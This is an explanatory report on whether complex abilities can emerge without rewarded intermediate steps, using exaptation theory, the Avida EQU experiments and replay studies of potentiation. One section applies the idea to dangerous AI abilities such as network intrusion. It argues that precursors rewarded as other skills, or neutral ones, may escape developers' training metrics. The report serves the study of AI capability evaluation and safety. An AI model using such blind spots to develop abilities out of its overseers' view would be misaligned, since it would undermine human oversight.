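# Can Complex AI Capabilities Appear Without Their Intermediate Steps Ever Being Rewarded?

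## What it means for an intermediate step to be rewarded

A complex ability depends on simpler parts and abilities. Bird flight takes feathers, a suitable skeleton and the reflexes to control both. Breaking into a computer network takes the ability to read code, notice a mistake in it and plan several moves ahead. In this report, the target ability is the complex ability whose origin needs explaining, and its precursors are the simpler parts and abilities it depends on. Evolutionary biologists have long asked how precursors could accumulate before the target ability existed to make them useful. The same question arises for neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, because developers train a network and find out afterwards what it can do, rather than designing its abilities part by part.

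Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, writes that the abilities of large language models (the networks behind chatbots) "often appear to emerge unexpectedly without explicit training". This combines two claims, that nobody trained for the ability and that it came as a surprise. Either can be true without the other. Judging the first requires knowing what evolution and training reward.

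### Selection on random mutations

A mutation is a change in an organism's hereditary material that occurs at random, whether or not it would help. Fitness measures how well the carriers of a variant survive and reproduce. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) gives the standard formula for how selection changes a variant's share of the population. If a variant has share q and relative fitness w, scaled so that the population average of w is 1, its share in the next generation is wq, a change of q(w − 1). For example, a variant with a 1% share and a relative fitness of 1.1 has a 1.1% share one generation later. The share shrinks when w is below 1, and when w is exactly 1, only chance changes it.

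This formula has no term for future benefits. A mutation that would be very useful combined with another that hasn't yet appeared spreads or vanishes according to what it does now. People who evolve computer programs instead of organisms can decide what raises fitness, so they can test how much the intermediate rewards matter. In the 2003 Avida experiment, the hardest function, EQU ("equals"), never evolved without rewards for simpler functions.

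### Gradient descent

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has many billions of them. Training needs a loss, a single number that is high when the network's outputs are bad. Gradient descent computes whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. A weight x changes at the rate −α ∂U/∂x, where U is the loss and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. If small changes to a weight don't affect the loss, the slope ∂U/∂x is zero and the weight doesn't change.

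Gradient descent is closely related to mutation and selection. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a scheme that adds a small random number to every weight and checks the change in loss, ΔU. The scheme always keeps a mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and keeps one that does with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the test stricter. A mutation that raises the loss by 1/β survives about 37% of the time, and with infinite β no mutation that raises the loss survives. They proved that for very small mutations, averaged over many runs, the network follows the same path as under gradient descent.

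The proof covers a single network and small mutations, but not populations whose members interact or mutations that alter the network's layout. Frank's result is broader because it puts natural selection and most training algorithms into one equation, but Frank presents that equation as a way of partitioning change, not as an empirical hypothesis. So evidence from evolution bears on neural networks, but it would be a mistake to apply a particular finding to them without checking that the conditions match.

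### What pretraining and reinforcement learning pay for

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the network reads a very large body of text and assigns probabilities to what each next token (a word or piece of a word) will be. As Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*, the loss on a token to which the network gave probability p is −log₂ p bits, and the pretraining loss is the average over all tokens. A probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three bits, 1/4 gives two and 1/2 gives one. Pretraining therefore rewards even a slight improvement in predicting any token, because it lowers the average loss.

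Training rewards accurate prediction, though, and rewards an ability only when it improves prediction. Nobody has to decide to teach addition, because the text contains sums, and a network that can add will predict the digits after an equals sign better than one that cannot. The reward for a skill depends on how often it helps and by how much. If a skill matters for one token in 100,000 and saves five bits there, learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00005 bits, a real reward but too small to notice on a chart of the total loss.

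In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole attempt, such as a proof or a program, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward gives credit only for a correct final result, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress. Under an outcome reward, an attempt with nine good steps and one fatal error scores the same as one with no good steps, and training reinforces every step of a successful attempt, including the useless ones.

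A formula in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, shows how much this stage depends on what the model can already do. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Ideally, each attempt's new probability is then proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β (here) is the weight of the penalty. If success earns 1, failure earns 0 and β is 0.5, the odds of success rise about sevenfold. A model that succeeded once in a thousand tries now succeeds about seven times in a thousand. A model that succeeded once in a billion tries still almost never succeeds, and in practice it does worse than the formula predicts, because training uses sampled attempts and a success that is never sampled has no effect.

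### Four cases for a precursor

Neither natural selection nor gradient descent rewards a change because of where it will lead. So if a precursor is rewarded as a step toward the target ability, that can only mean that partial forms of the ability are already rewarded. Gould and Vrba (1982) discuss a scenario like this for birds in *Exaptation*, without claiming that it is true. In this scenario, once some ancestor could fly a little, any change to its feathers that improved its flight raised its fitness for that reason. A dense reward that gives a model credit for each test its program passes works the same way.

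A precursor can also be rewarded for some other use. In the same scenario, feathers first spread because they kept the animal warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped it catch insects. Neither use involved flying, but together they produced most of a wing. A comparable skill in a language model would be finding bugs, which training rewards because it helps repair software, but which is also a large part of breaking into software.

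In the neutral case, the precursor does not affect fitness or reward when it arises. For example, organisms sometimes acquire a spare copy of a gene. The original still works, so the spare can change without harm or benefit. Gould and Vrba cite the geneticist Susumu Ohno, who argued in 1970 that only redundant copies could collect the mutations that selection would otherwise remove, and so become new genes.

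The last case is the harmful step, which biologists call deleterious. Suppose a mutation has a relative fitness of 0.95 and is beneficial only in combination with a second mutation. If the first mutation starts at 1% of the population and the second does not occur, the first falls to about 0.08% in fifty generations. The second mutation has to occur while carriers of the first remain. In the scheme that Whitelam and colleagues analysed, a harmful step is a change that raises the loss but is kept anyway, which happens often when β is low and never when β is infinite.

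A precursor can move from one of these cases to another. Feathers moved from the second to the first as soon as flight became advantageous.

### Exaptation

Biologists call the second case exaptation. Gould and Vrba proposed calling a feature an adaptation only if selection built it for its present role, and an exaptation if it arose in some other way and took on that role later. The concept answers an objection to Darwin that St George Mivart raised in 1871, usually phrased as "what good is 5% of a wing?" Such a wing may be useless for flight but still provide good insulation.

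Gould and Vrba meant "exaptation" to also cover features that selection never built for anything. These include neutral features and by-products of something else that selection favoured or that growth makes unavoidable. Darwin's example was the open seams in the skull of a newborn mammal. They ease birth and may be indispensable to it, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg, have them too. Gould and Vrba thought biologists had neglected this half of the concept.

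The answer depends on what "never rewarded" means. If it means never rewarded as a step to the target, then the familiar kind of exaptation is enough, and the feather story, if it is right, is an example. If it means that the precursors were never rewarded for anything, only neutral and harmful steps qualify, and evidence for those is much harder to find. The skull seams also show that a trait's present usefulness is a poor guide to its origin. Establishing the origin requires the trait's history, which Gould and Vrba admit is often hard to reconstruct for living things. The history is easier to recover for evolving programs and neural networks, because an experimenter can save every ancestor, or save checkpoints (copies of a model at successive points in its training), and examine them later.

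### Three senses of "abrupt"

Some jumps occur only in the measured score, because many tests mark each answer simply right or wrong. Zhao describes a model whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every question while its accuracy may stay at zero, since a wrong answer still ranks slightly higher. With a little more training, accuracy jumps, although little has changed inside the network. Grading the same checkpoints by the probability of the correct answer would show a steady rise.

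In a jump in behaviour, the network starts doing something it could not do shortly before, and better grading does not remove the jump. The best-known example is grokking. A network trained on part of an addition table for clock arithmetic, where the numbers wrap around, first memorises the sums it has seen. It fails on the others for a long time, then comes to get nearly all of them right. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) distinguishes this from abrupt learning, in which the training loss drops suddenly. In grokking, the training loss settles long before the network gets the unseen sums right.

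Another kind of jump occurs in the internal mechanism, when the parts that carry out the task form within a short stretch of training. Behaviour can jump even when the mechanism develops gradually. Researchers who looked inside the addition networks found that the wave-like features the final method relies on had been growing throughout the long period of failure. Hidden progress is change of this kind that the headline score does not show.

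An ability can appear abruptly, in any of these senses, whether or not the steps towards it were rewarded. It can also appear gradually in either case.

| | Appears gradually | Appears abruptly |
|---|---|---|
| **Partial forms of the target ability earn reward** | Feathers improving for flight, a little at a time | In-context learning in language models |
| **Partial forms of the target ability earn nothing as such** | Bone becoming able to bear weight while selection favours it as a mineral store | A spare gene copy that changes without effect until one last mutation gives it a function |

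In-context learning is the use of earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Pretraining rewards any improvement in it, however small. Yet *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an analysis of 34 models in which every model with more than one layer went through an abrupt transition after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. This is an imperfect example of abrupt change despite rewarded intermediate steps, because some of the internal parts may have brought little reward until the others were in place.

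The bone example rests on a hypothesis that Gould and Vrba take from the zoologist Beverly Halstead: the earliest vertebrates stored calcium phosphate in the skin as a metabolic reserve, and bone came to support the body only much later. If the tissue stiffened as the reserve grew, its capacity to bear weight increased gradually without being selected for. Pievani and Serrelli (2011) make the general point that exaptation is not a "saltationist" idea, meaning it does not imply evolution by leaps.

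### Why this matters for dangerous abilities

The measures most readily available to an AI developer are the ones that training optimises. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards partly on it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of the rival developer Anthropic but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises the difficulties Pachocki himself listed, including that the measure is detached from evaluations a developer could act on.

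How much a developer can learn from such numbers depends on which of the four cases holds. Suppose the dangerous ability is breaking into computer networks. If training rewards partial success at this, the developer can watch that score rise. If training rewards the precursors as debugging skill, the debugging score rises instead, and the developer may well take this for good news. Neutral precursors don't change any score, and those that reduce reward show up as a slight drop, if at all. A developer who tracks only what training rewards may therefore miss much of what the model is learning.

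## The Avida experiment: a complex function with and without rewards for simpler ones

Avida is a software platform in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete, and it can store the complete ancestry of every program. The physicist Chris Adami began it at Caltech in the early 1990s because he wanted a form of digital life that he could experiment on as microbiologists experiment on bacteria (O'Neill 2003, *Digital Evolution*).

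Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to study how mutation and selection can build something that depends on many parts working together, such as an eye. Their complex feature was a logic function, EQU, and they varied which simpler functions earned a reward.

### Digital organisms and the reward table

A digital organism is a program whose genome is a loop of instructions, each drawn from a set of 26. A simulated processor runs them one after another. Some instructions copy the genome into a new organism. Others read in numbers, move them between the processor's memory slots or write out a result. Copying errors can make an offspring differ from its single parent. Fitness is the rate at which an organism reproduces. The researchers set the rewards, but each mutation's effect on fitness depended on what the altered program did.

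Only one of the 26 instructions, nand ("not and"), performs logic. It compares two strings of 32 bits position by position, writing 0 where both have a 1 and 1 everywhere else. An organism can compute the other logic functions by running nand several times, using earlier results as inputs. AND, for example, takes two nands. The first combines the strings, and the second combines the result with itself, which flips every bit. EQU, which writes a 1 wherever the two strings match, takes at least five nands, more than any other function of one or two inputs. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions and could not copy itself.

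Organisms need energy, in the form of processor time, to run their instructions. Performing a logic function multiplied an organism's energy supply by 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations the function requires.

| Function | Writes a 1 when | Fewest nands | Multiplies energy by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
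| OR_N | one chosen input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | one chosen input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs match | 5 | 32 |

An organism could earn the reward for each function only once in its life, and only if all 32 bits were correct. Rewards for different functions multiplied, so an organism that performed NOT, AND and OR got 2 × 4 × 8 = 64 times the energy of one that performed none. Energy also rose in proportion to genome length, which offset the extra time needed to copy a longer genome.

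Each population started with 3,600 identical copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen of its instructions did the copying, and the other 35 did nothing. The processor miscopied an instruction 0.25% of the time. It also inserted an extra instruction in 5% of genomes and dropped one in another 5%, so offspring of the ancestor carried 0.225 mutations on average. Each newborn took over a cell on a grid and killed the occupant, which kept the population from growing. A run lasted 100,000 updates, or about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's pace. In one update, an average organism executes 30 instructions. The ancestor performed none of the nine functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest.

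### How often EQU evolved

When all nine functions were rewarded, EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations (46%). The researchers then removed the rewards for one or two of the simpler functions at a time. This gave 36 environments, eight missing one reward and 28 missing two, and they ran ten populations in each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%) and at least once in every environment, so no single reward or pair of rewards for simpler functions was essential. The missing rewards may have made EQU somewhat less likely to evolve, but the difference falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.076).

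The family trees of the 23 successful populations support the same conclusion. The parents of the first organisms to perform EQU could carry out between four and eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven, and each of the eight was missing from at least one parent. Many different programs can do the same job. *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, 2017) reports Avida genomes that perform the same functions but differ at all 100 positions.

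In a further 50 populations, only EQU was rewarded, still by a factor of 32, and it never evolved. These populations had more chances to find it, trying an average of 21.5 million genotypes each compared with 12.2 million when every function was rewarded, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter. EQU may still be possible under these conditions, since even if each population had a 5% chance of evolving it, all 50 would fail about one time in 13. But the true chance must be far below the 46% seen when every function was rewarded.

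A blind search is very unlikely to find EQU. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions. Fortuna and colleagues drew 1.5 billion random 100-instruction genomes before they had a thousand that could copy themselves, and none of that thousand performed any of the nine functions.

Each EQU-only population started from a working organism, though, so its search was not blind. A later experiment helps to explain why these populations still failed. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, ran 20 populations in which no function was rewarded. Seven of the eight simpler functions still appeared by mutation, but very few organisms had them, and neither XOR nor EQU appeared. NOT peaked at an average of 97 organisms out of 3,600. NOR appeared in 12 of the 20 populations, but never in more than eight organisms at once.

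So mutation can produce many of the precursors without any reward, but copying errors soon break them. Until then, only a handful of organisms carry each one, so a further mutation has few chances to build on it. A reward makes the carriers multiply. Once most of the population performs NOR, thousands of organisms could receive the next useful mutation, and selection removes offspring in which NOR has broken.

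Lenski and colleagues tested the removal of one, two and all eight simpler rewards, but no numbers in between. Nelson and Sanford (2013), in *Computational Evolution Experiments Reveal a Net Loss of Genetic Information Despite Selection*, removed the rewards one after another, with 20 populations at each stage. After six removals, EQU evolved in one population when the easiest functions had lost their rewards first, leaving NOR and XOR rewarded besides EQU, and in none when the hardest had lost theirs first, leaving NOT and NAND. With seven or eight rewards removed, it never evolved in either order. They conclude that at least two simpler functions must be rewarded for EQU to evolve. That exact number rests on one success in 20 populations, but the results show fairly clearly that no particular simpler reward is necessary and that EQU becomes very unlikely to evolve when most of them are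 missing.

### One lineage, step by step

Lenski and colleagues traced the direct line of descent in one successful population, from the ancestor to the most common organism at the end of the run. They counted a step whenever an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. EQU appeared at step 111, a little over a quarter of the way through the run. Of the 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 18 lowered it and 48 were neutral.

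Only 13 of the 45 beneficial steps gave the organism a function its parent lacked, and six of those replaced a simpler function with a harder one. The other 32 must have made copying more efficient, since fitness in Avida is the product of an organism's rewards and its copying efficiency. Much of what selection favoured therefore had no direct connection with logic functions.

Fifteen of the harmful steps lowered fitness by less than 3%. Mutations with such small effects can spread by chance or by hitchhiking, in which a beneficial mutation arises soon afterwards in the same lineage and carries the harmful one along with it. Two other steps cut fitness by more than half. One of them damaged the copying process, and the next mutation, at a distant place in the genome, repaired the damage.

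The other came at step 110. It destroyed NAND, which had doubled the reward, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. In one of their offspring, the next mutation produced EQU but destroyed AND, which had multiplied the reward by four. By the reward table, the two steps together divided the reward by eight and multiplied it by 32, leaving it four times what it was before step 110.

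To test whether EQU depended on the loss of NAND or arose despite it, the researchers took the first organism that performed EQU and reversed the mutation from step 110. EQU disappeared, so the mutation was necessary for EQU in that genome. The mutation was harmful only because the experiment rewarded NAND. The rewards for simpler functions helped EQU evolve, but the reward for NAND also hindered it at this step.

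In five of the 23 successful populations, the step just before EQU reduced fitness, and in three of those five, reversing it removed EQU. Earlier harmful steps were not tested this way, so at least three lineages depended on one. O'Neill reports that in 2003 Lenski was already running experiments on this question, which checked each mutation before it entered the population and allowed or blocked it according to its effect on fitness.

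In *Evolution*, a commentary from the standpoint of population genetics, Barton and Zuidema (2003) found the harmful steps less surprising than they look. Some harmful mutations will spread by chance in a population of only 3,600. Because the organisms are asexual, their genomes don't mix, so a harmful mutation stays with a later one that makes it useful. The mutation rate is also high enough for the second mutation to arrive before the first has died out. Barton and Zuidema point out that mutation rates at each site are too low for this to happen often in most living organisms, though they give RNA molecules as an exception. When one base of a matched pair in the folded molecule changes, the pairing breaks, and a change in the other base soon restores it.

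### Sudden in behaviour, gradual in construction

A single changed instruction produced EQU in one generation, but EQU also depended on many other instructions. The researchers took the first organism with EQU, whose genome had 60 instructions, and replaced each instruction in turn with a blank. EQU stopped working in 35 cases. Eight of those 35 instructions came from the ancestor. The other 27 had evolved since, 26 of them before any organism in the lineage had performed EQU.

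Selection had kept many of these instructions for other reasons. Twenty-two of the 35 were also essential to simpler functions that the organism still performed, and three were essential to copying. A mutation that broke an instruction in either group would have reduced the organism's fitness even before EQU existed. At least ten of the 35 were essential only to EQU, although some of them may have been used for AND or NAND before the organism lost those functions.

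The jump was partly due to the scoring, which gave no credit for an output with 31 of 32 bits correct. A test that gave credit for each correct bit would have scored the parent of the first EQU performer at about 24 out of 32, because the parent could perform AND, which agrees with EQU for three of the four possible pairs of input bits. The score would still have risen from about 24 to 32 in one generation. It would also have been a poor guide to progress, because an organism that performed XOR would have scored zero even though it only needed to invert its output to perform EQU.

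The other populations show the same combination. In 19 of the 23, the organism that first performed EQU differed from its parent by one mutation, and in the other four by two. These last steps came after 50 to 720 earlier ones. Blanking out instructions one at a time showed that EQU depended on 17 to 43 of them, with a median of 28. The true numbers are probably somewhat higher, since this method misses an instruction when a spare can take over its work, as happened in the organism that scored 17.

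The final mutation was almost always valuable only because it produced EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations, it would have lowered fitness if EQU had not been rewarded, usually because it broke a simpler function. Nobody could have predicted from earlier fitness alone that the next step would raise fitness so much. Even a researcher with the full genome would have had trouble, because the blanking test can identify the parts of EQU only in an organism that already performs it.

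### The "stacked the deck" objection

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that evolution could assemble from simpler, useful ones. They replied that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires". Darwin argued that complex organs develop from structures that were already useful, often for something else. A test of that idea has to compare populations in which simpler functions are rewarded with populations in which they are not. EQU never evolved in the populations without those rewards.

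Advocates of intelligent design, who hold that some features of living things are too complex to have evolved, objected to the experiment. Richard Hoppe's blog post *Evolving Complex Stuff*, on The Panda's Thumb, quotes the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski as objecting that the simulation "presupposes the very point at issue". Dembski argued that a complex system can contain working parts without every part having been useful at some earlier time. Winston Ewert later complained similarly that Avida's designers had picked a feature that would evolve easily and had assumed that realistic cases are like it. Hoppe replied in *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), also on The Panda's Thumb, that nobody can test a hypothesis while ignoring the conditions it specifies, and that the researchers had run 37 control environments.

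Hoppe is right about the logic of the experiment. The experiment also refutes a well-known argument by the biochemist Michael Behe, that evolution could not build a system step by step if removing any one of its parts stops it working. Behe called such systems irreducibly complex. The 35 instructions behind EQU meet that definition, and they evolved. But Ewert is right on another point: an experiment in which the researchers supply the useful precursors cannot show that a particular organ in nature had them. Barton and Zuidema say something similar from within evolutionary biology. They note that population genetics can predict how a population will climb towards higher fitness once the fitness of each variant is known, but not which variants exist or how fit they are.

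The two sides agree that rewarding simpler functions helps Avida evolve complex ones. Ewert, Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Evolutionary Synthesis of Nand Logic*, described these rewards as "stair steps" that give the search information about its target, and reported that Avida performs worse without them. Lenski told O'Neill that complex features can evolve provided the environment favours some, though not necessarily all, of the transitional forms, even if it favours them for different functions. The two sides disagree about how often such steps occur in nature.

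How close the rewarded precursors were to EQU is also debatable. No organism was rewarded for a partly correct EQU, so the simpler functions count as precursors rewarded for some other use. But they were closer to EQU than warmth is to flight. All nine functions are built from the same instruction, their rewards rise with the number of nands needed, and XOR is EQU with every bit flipped. EQU still evolved in at least one of ten populations when the reward for XOR was removed, alone or together with the reward for any other function, so the nearest precursor did not have to be rewarded. The experiment is weaker evidence about an ability whose rewarded precursors are all quite unlike it.

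### The size of the rewards

The smallest reward in the 2003 experiment doubled an organism's energy, but beneficial mutations in nature rarely have so large an effect. Nelson and Sanford (2011) therefore gave all nine functions the same bonus and varied its size across 20 sets of runs, from zero to a doubling of fitness. They counted a function as having evolved if at least half the population performed it at the end. No function evolved with bonuses of 7.5% or less. With a 25% bonus, an average of 5.8 of the nine evolved, compared with 8.6 under the standard rewards. Nelson and Sanford estimated that half would evolve with a bonus of about 20%. Functions that had already evolved under the standard rewards also disappeared when the bonus was cut to 7.5% or less.

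So a precursor can be rewarded and still be lost, if the reward is too small to outweigh the rate at which mutations destroy it. The 7.5% figure does not carry over to other systems, however. Nelson and Sanford used a copying error rate of 0.75% per instruction, three times the rate in the 2003 experiment. At that rate, a function that depends on ten instructions has at least one copying error in about 7% of offspring, so a bonus of 7.5% would barely make up for the damage. Where copying is more accurate, much smaller advantages can spread. Nelson and Sanford cite a mutation in the bacterium *E. coli* that raised fitness by about 1.4% and spread to almost the entire population within 2,000 generations. They accept that the threshold will differ between systems.

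Nelson and Sanford's work is part of a wider argument against the standard account of evolution. Sanford, a plant geneticist and young-earth creationist, coined the term "genetic entropy" for the idea that species decline because slightly harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection can remove them. In their 2013 paper, Nelson and Sanford used their Avida runs and a separate simulation to argue that evolution under realistic conditions causes a net loss of genetic information, and they warned of declining fitness in humans. Contributors to the Peaceful Science forum thread *Avida and Genetic Entropy* rejected that conclusion. One argued that counting harmful mutations cannot show that a population is heading for extinction, because much of selection depends only on how organisms compare with one another. No population has ever been free of harmful mutations, and a count shows at most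 how far a population falls short of that ideal.

These replies address genetic entropy and do not dispute the results of the Avida runs, which can be judged separately. Where the runs overlap with the 2003 experiment, the results agree. EQU did not evolve in either without rewards for simpler functions.

Other changes to the settings make EQU much easier to evolve. Discover (2005) reports that Charles Ofria, one of Lenski's co-authors, repeated the experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms process, divided into a separate stock for each function. The reward for a function then fell as more organisms used it, and several kinds of organism could live side by side, each specialising in different functions. EQU evolved in every population, in about a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that the variety of species was responsible, because it gave evolution several starting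 points for EQU instead of one. The rate of 23 in 50, like the 7.5% threshold, therefore depends on the experiment's settings. Simpler functions were rewarded in both versions, and changing how the rewards were arranged raised the share of populations that evolved EQU from about half to all.

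## Replay experiments: how earlier mutations make a later ability likely

In the 2003 Avida lineage, reversing the mutation at step 110 removed EQU, so that genome needed the mutation to perform EQU. If the mutation had never occurred, the lineage might still have reached EQU by another route. To find out, researchers restart evolution many times from a saved ancestor and count how often the ability appears. They can do this with bacteria, which can be frozen and revived years later, and with digital organisms, which are easy to store. Stephen Jay Gould called the idea "replaying the tape of life" and thought it impossible, as it is for life as a whole.

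### Measuring potentiation

The potentiation of a starting point is the probability that evolution from there will produce the target ability. Researchers estimate it as the share of reruns in which the ability evolves. If the ability evolves in 4 of 50 reruns from a parent and in 40 of 50 from its offspring, the mutation between them raised potentiation from 8% to 80%. Ferguson's *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (2024) distinguishes potentiating mutations, which raise this probability, from the actualizing mutation, which produces the ability. A potentiating mutation may become a working part of the ability, or it may only make the ability easier to evolve.

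Ferguson gives an idealised example in which three mutations, A, B and C, together produce a very useful trait. Each is equally beneficial alone. A and B together are slightly better still, but C combined with either of them is harmful. A population that acquires A or B first can reach the trait through improvements alone, while one that acquires C first must either pass through a harmful combination or gain two mutations at once. Acquiring C first therefore makes the trait much less likely to evolve, even though C is initially as beneficial as A or B.

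These estimates are noisy. If the true potentiation is 50%, an estimate from 50 reruns will usually fall within about 14 percentage points of it. Potentiation also depends on more than the genome. Each of Ferguson's reruns lasted only for the time remaining in the original run, so later ancestors had less time to evolve the ability. In a separate experiment on a rapidly changing population, Ferguson found that rearranging the organisms lowered potentiation, even though their genomes stayed the same.

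### Four lineages that evolved learning

In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) replayed the evolution of associative learning, the ability to discover what a signal means and act on it later. Each organism had to follow a path, and at every point it could read a number that served as a cue for the right move. The cue for "forward" was always 0 and the cue for "backward", needed after a mistake, was always −1, so evolution could build both responses into the genome. The cues for "left" and "right" were random positive numbers that differed between organisms. Because a left turn always came before the first right turn, the best strategy was to remember the first positive cue as "left" and treat any other positive cue as "right".

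Each additional correct move raised fitness by 25%, and each mistake cancelled one correct move, so the reward for following the path was dense. But storing a cue or comparing two cues earned nothing unless it improved the organism's moves.

Learning evolved and lasted in 16 of 200 populations, each of which ran for about 3,600 generations. Another 140 settled on error correction, in which organisms always got one kind of turn right but got the other kind wrong, backed up and tried again. In 24, the organisms barely navigated. The remaining 20 evolved mixed or unreliable strategies, and two of these had evolved learning and then lost it.

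Ferguson and Ofria then chose the three shortest of the 16 successful lineages and a fourth, the shortest that had passed through error correction. They ran 50 replays from every fiftieth step, up to step 1,000, to find the stretch where potentiation rose most. They then ran 50 replays from every step in that stretch, or 2,500 to 5,000 replays per lineage. In each lineage, one step raised potentiation by 36 to 64 percentage points.

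| Lineage | Most potentiating step | Potentiation | Effect on fitness at the time | Learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | Rose to 92% | Neutral | 53 steps later |
| B | 104 | Rose from 44% to 80% | Beneficial | 91 steps later |
| C | 279 | Rose by 64 points | Harmful | 26 steps later |
| D | 548 | Rose by 50 points | Neutral | 8 steps later |

In lineage A, potentiation stayed near its starting value of 8% for most of the first 400 steps. At step 432, a mutation added an instruction that compared two numbers. The mutation had no effect on fitness, but potentiation rose above 50% for the first time. Potentiation then drifted back down to 20% by step 480. The genome had contained code that stored the cue for a left turn, which a learner would need. Nothing used that code yet, so mutations broke it, as they do with unrewarded logic functions.

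The mutation at step 484 made an important instruction in the program's main loop redundant. Fitness did not change, but later mutations could now alter that instruction without breaking the program. At step 516, a mutation replaced it with a right turn, which let the organism travel a little further. At step 525, the organism began to use the comparison from step 432, but in a form that worked only if a particular one of the two random cues was larger. This was true for half of all organisms, and those could learn. The mutation at step 537 substituted a comparison that worked whichever cue was larger, so every organism with that genome could learn. All the other mutations between steps 484 and 537 fell in parts of the genome that the organism never ran.

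In lineage C, the mutation that did most to make reliable learning likely, at step 279, at first stopped learning altogether. By step 278, the organisms already learned in some cases, using a "less than" comparison that worked only if the left cue was the smaller one. The mutation at step 279 led to a test of whether two cues were equal, which works whatever the numbers are. The rest of the program did not yet suit the new test, so the organisms stopped learning and their fitness fell. The next step recovered part of the loss. Step 285 then combined with the mutation from step 279 to raise fitness far above its earlier level, and reliable learning followed at step 305.

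The beneficial step in lineage B moved a left turn earlier in the program, so that the organism no longer got stuck in an endless loop. It also made the program skip a large block of instructions, which it was still skipping when learning evolved 91 steps later. Ferguson and Ofria think the skipped block had been an obstacle, but they could not trace the whole route to learning, because 34 of the mutations in between changed how the program ran.

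To see how these steps worked, Ferguson and Ofria counted how many genomes one or two mutations away could learn. In lineage D, the step raised the number two mutations away from under 800 to over 100,000. Step 484 in lineage A raised the number only from 2 to 9, out of about 56 million, but those learners were now thousands of times fitter. There were no learners within two mutations of step 104 in lineage B or step 432 in lineage A. In lineage C, the potentiating step reduced both the number of nearby learners and their fitness. Searching only nearby genomes can therefore miss a large rise in potentiation or even make it look like a fall.

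### Fifty more lineages, and ten that never learned

Ferguson and Ofria acknowledge that their choice of lineages could bias the results. All four lineages ended in learning, so potentiation had to reach a high level at some point in each. Choosing short lineages may also have favoured those in which potentiation rose in large jumps. And studying only successful lineages cannot show how often potentiation rises without leading to learning.

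The follow-up in Ferguson's dissertation removes some of this bias by replaying every successful lineage from a larger set of runs. The task was harder because the first turn could now be in either direction, and learning evolved in only 50 of 4,000 populations (1.25%). The largest single-step rise in potentiation in each of the 50 lineages ranged from 20 to 88 percentage points, with an average of about 42. Most steps had very little effect, and the median change across all the steps replayed was zero. The largest rise usually came from one mutation. In 30 lineages, the step with the largest rise consisted of a single mutation, and in 14 of the other 20, only one of the mutations in that step raised potentiation on its own. In two lineages, the step consisted of two mutations that would each have been lethal alone.

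Ferguson reports that the largest rise in each of the 50 lineages was statistically significant, but nine were significant only at the 5% level. That is weak evidence, because each rise was picked as the largest of at least 50 differences. If the true potentiation stayed at 50%, neighbouring estimates would typically differ by about 10 points by chance, and the largest of 50 such differences would often exceed 20 points. The smallest of the reported rises may therefore be partly noise, although chance cannot explain the larger ones. Ferguson also ran new replays for the 20 steps with several mutations, to separate their effects, and these confirmed an effect on potentiation in 18 cases.

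Ferguson also replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. In seven of them, the potentiation of learning never went above 6%. In one it reached 46% and then fell, so high potentiation can be lost, as it was for a time in lineage A. Ten lineages are too few to estimate how often this happens. In the same ten lineages, the potentiation of the behaviour they ended up with, such as error correction, rose by 26 to 64 percentage points over 50 steps, so large rises are not unique to learning.

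### Evolution without harmful or neutral mutations

Replays can also measure how much evolution relies on steps that bring no immediate benefit. Covert (2010), in *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations*, ran the experiment Lenski had described to O'Neill, in which the software tests every mutant before it enters the population. The environment rewarded the same nine logic functions as in 2003. Each treatment had 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms, which evolved for about 45,000 generations. In some treatments the software undid each harmful mutation. This reduces the supply of new variation, so in others it replaced the harmful mutation with a random mutation of a permitted kind. Covert also ran versions that allowed harmful mutations if they reduced fitness by less than 1%.

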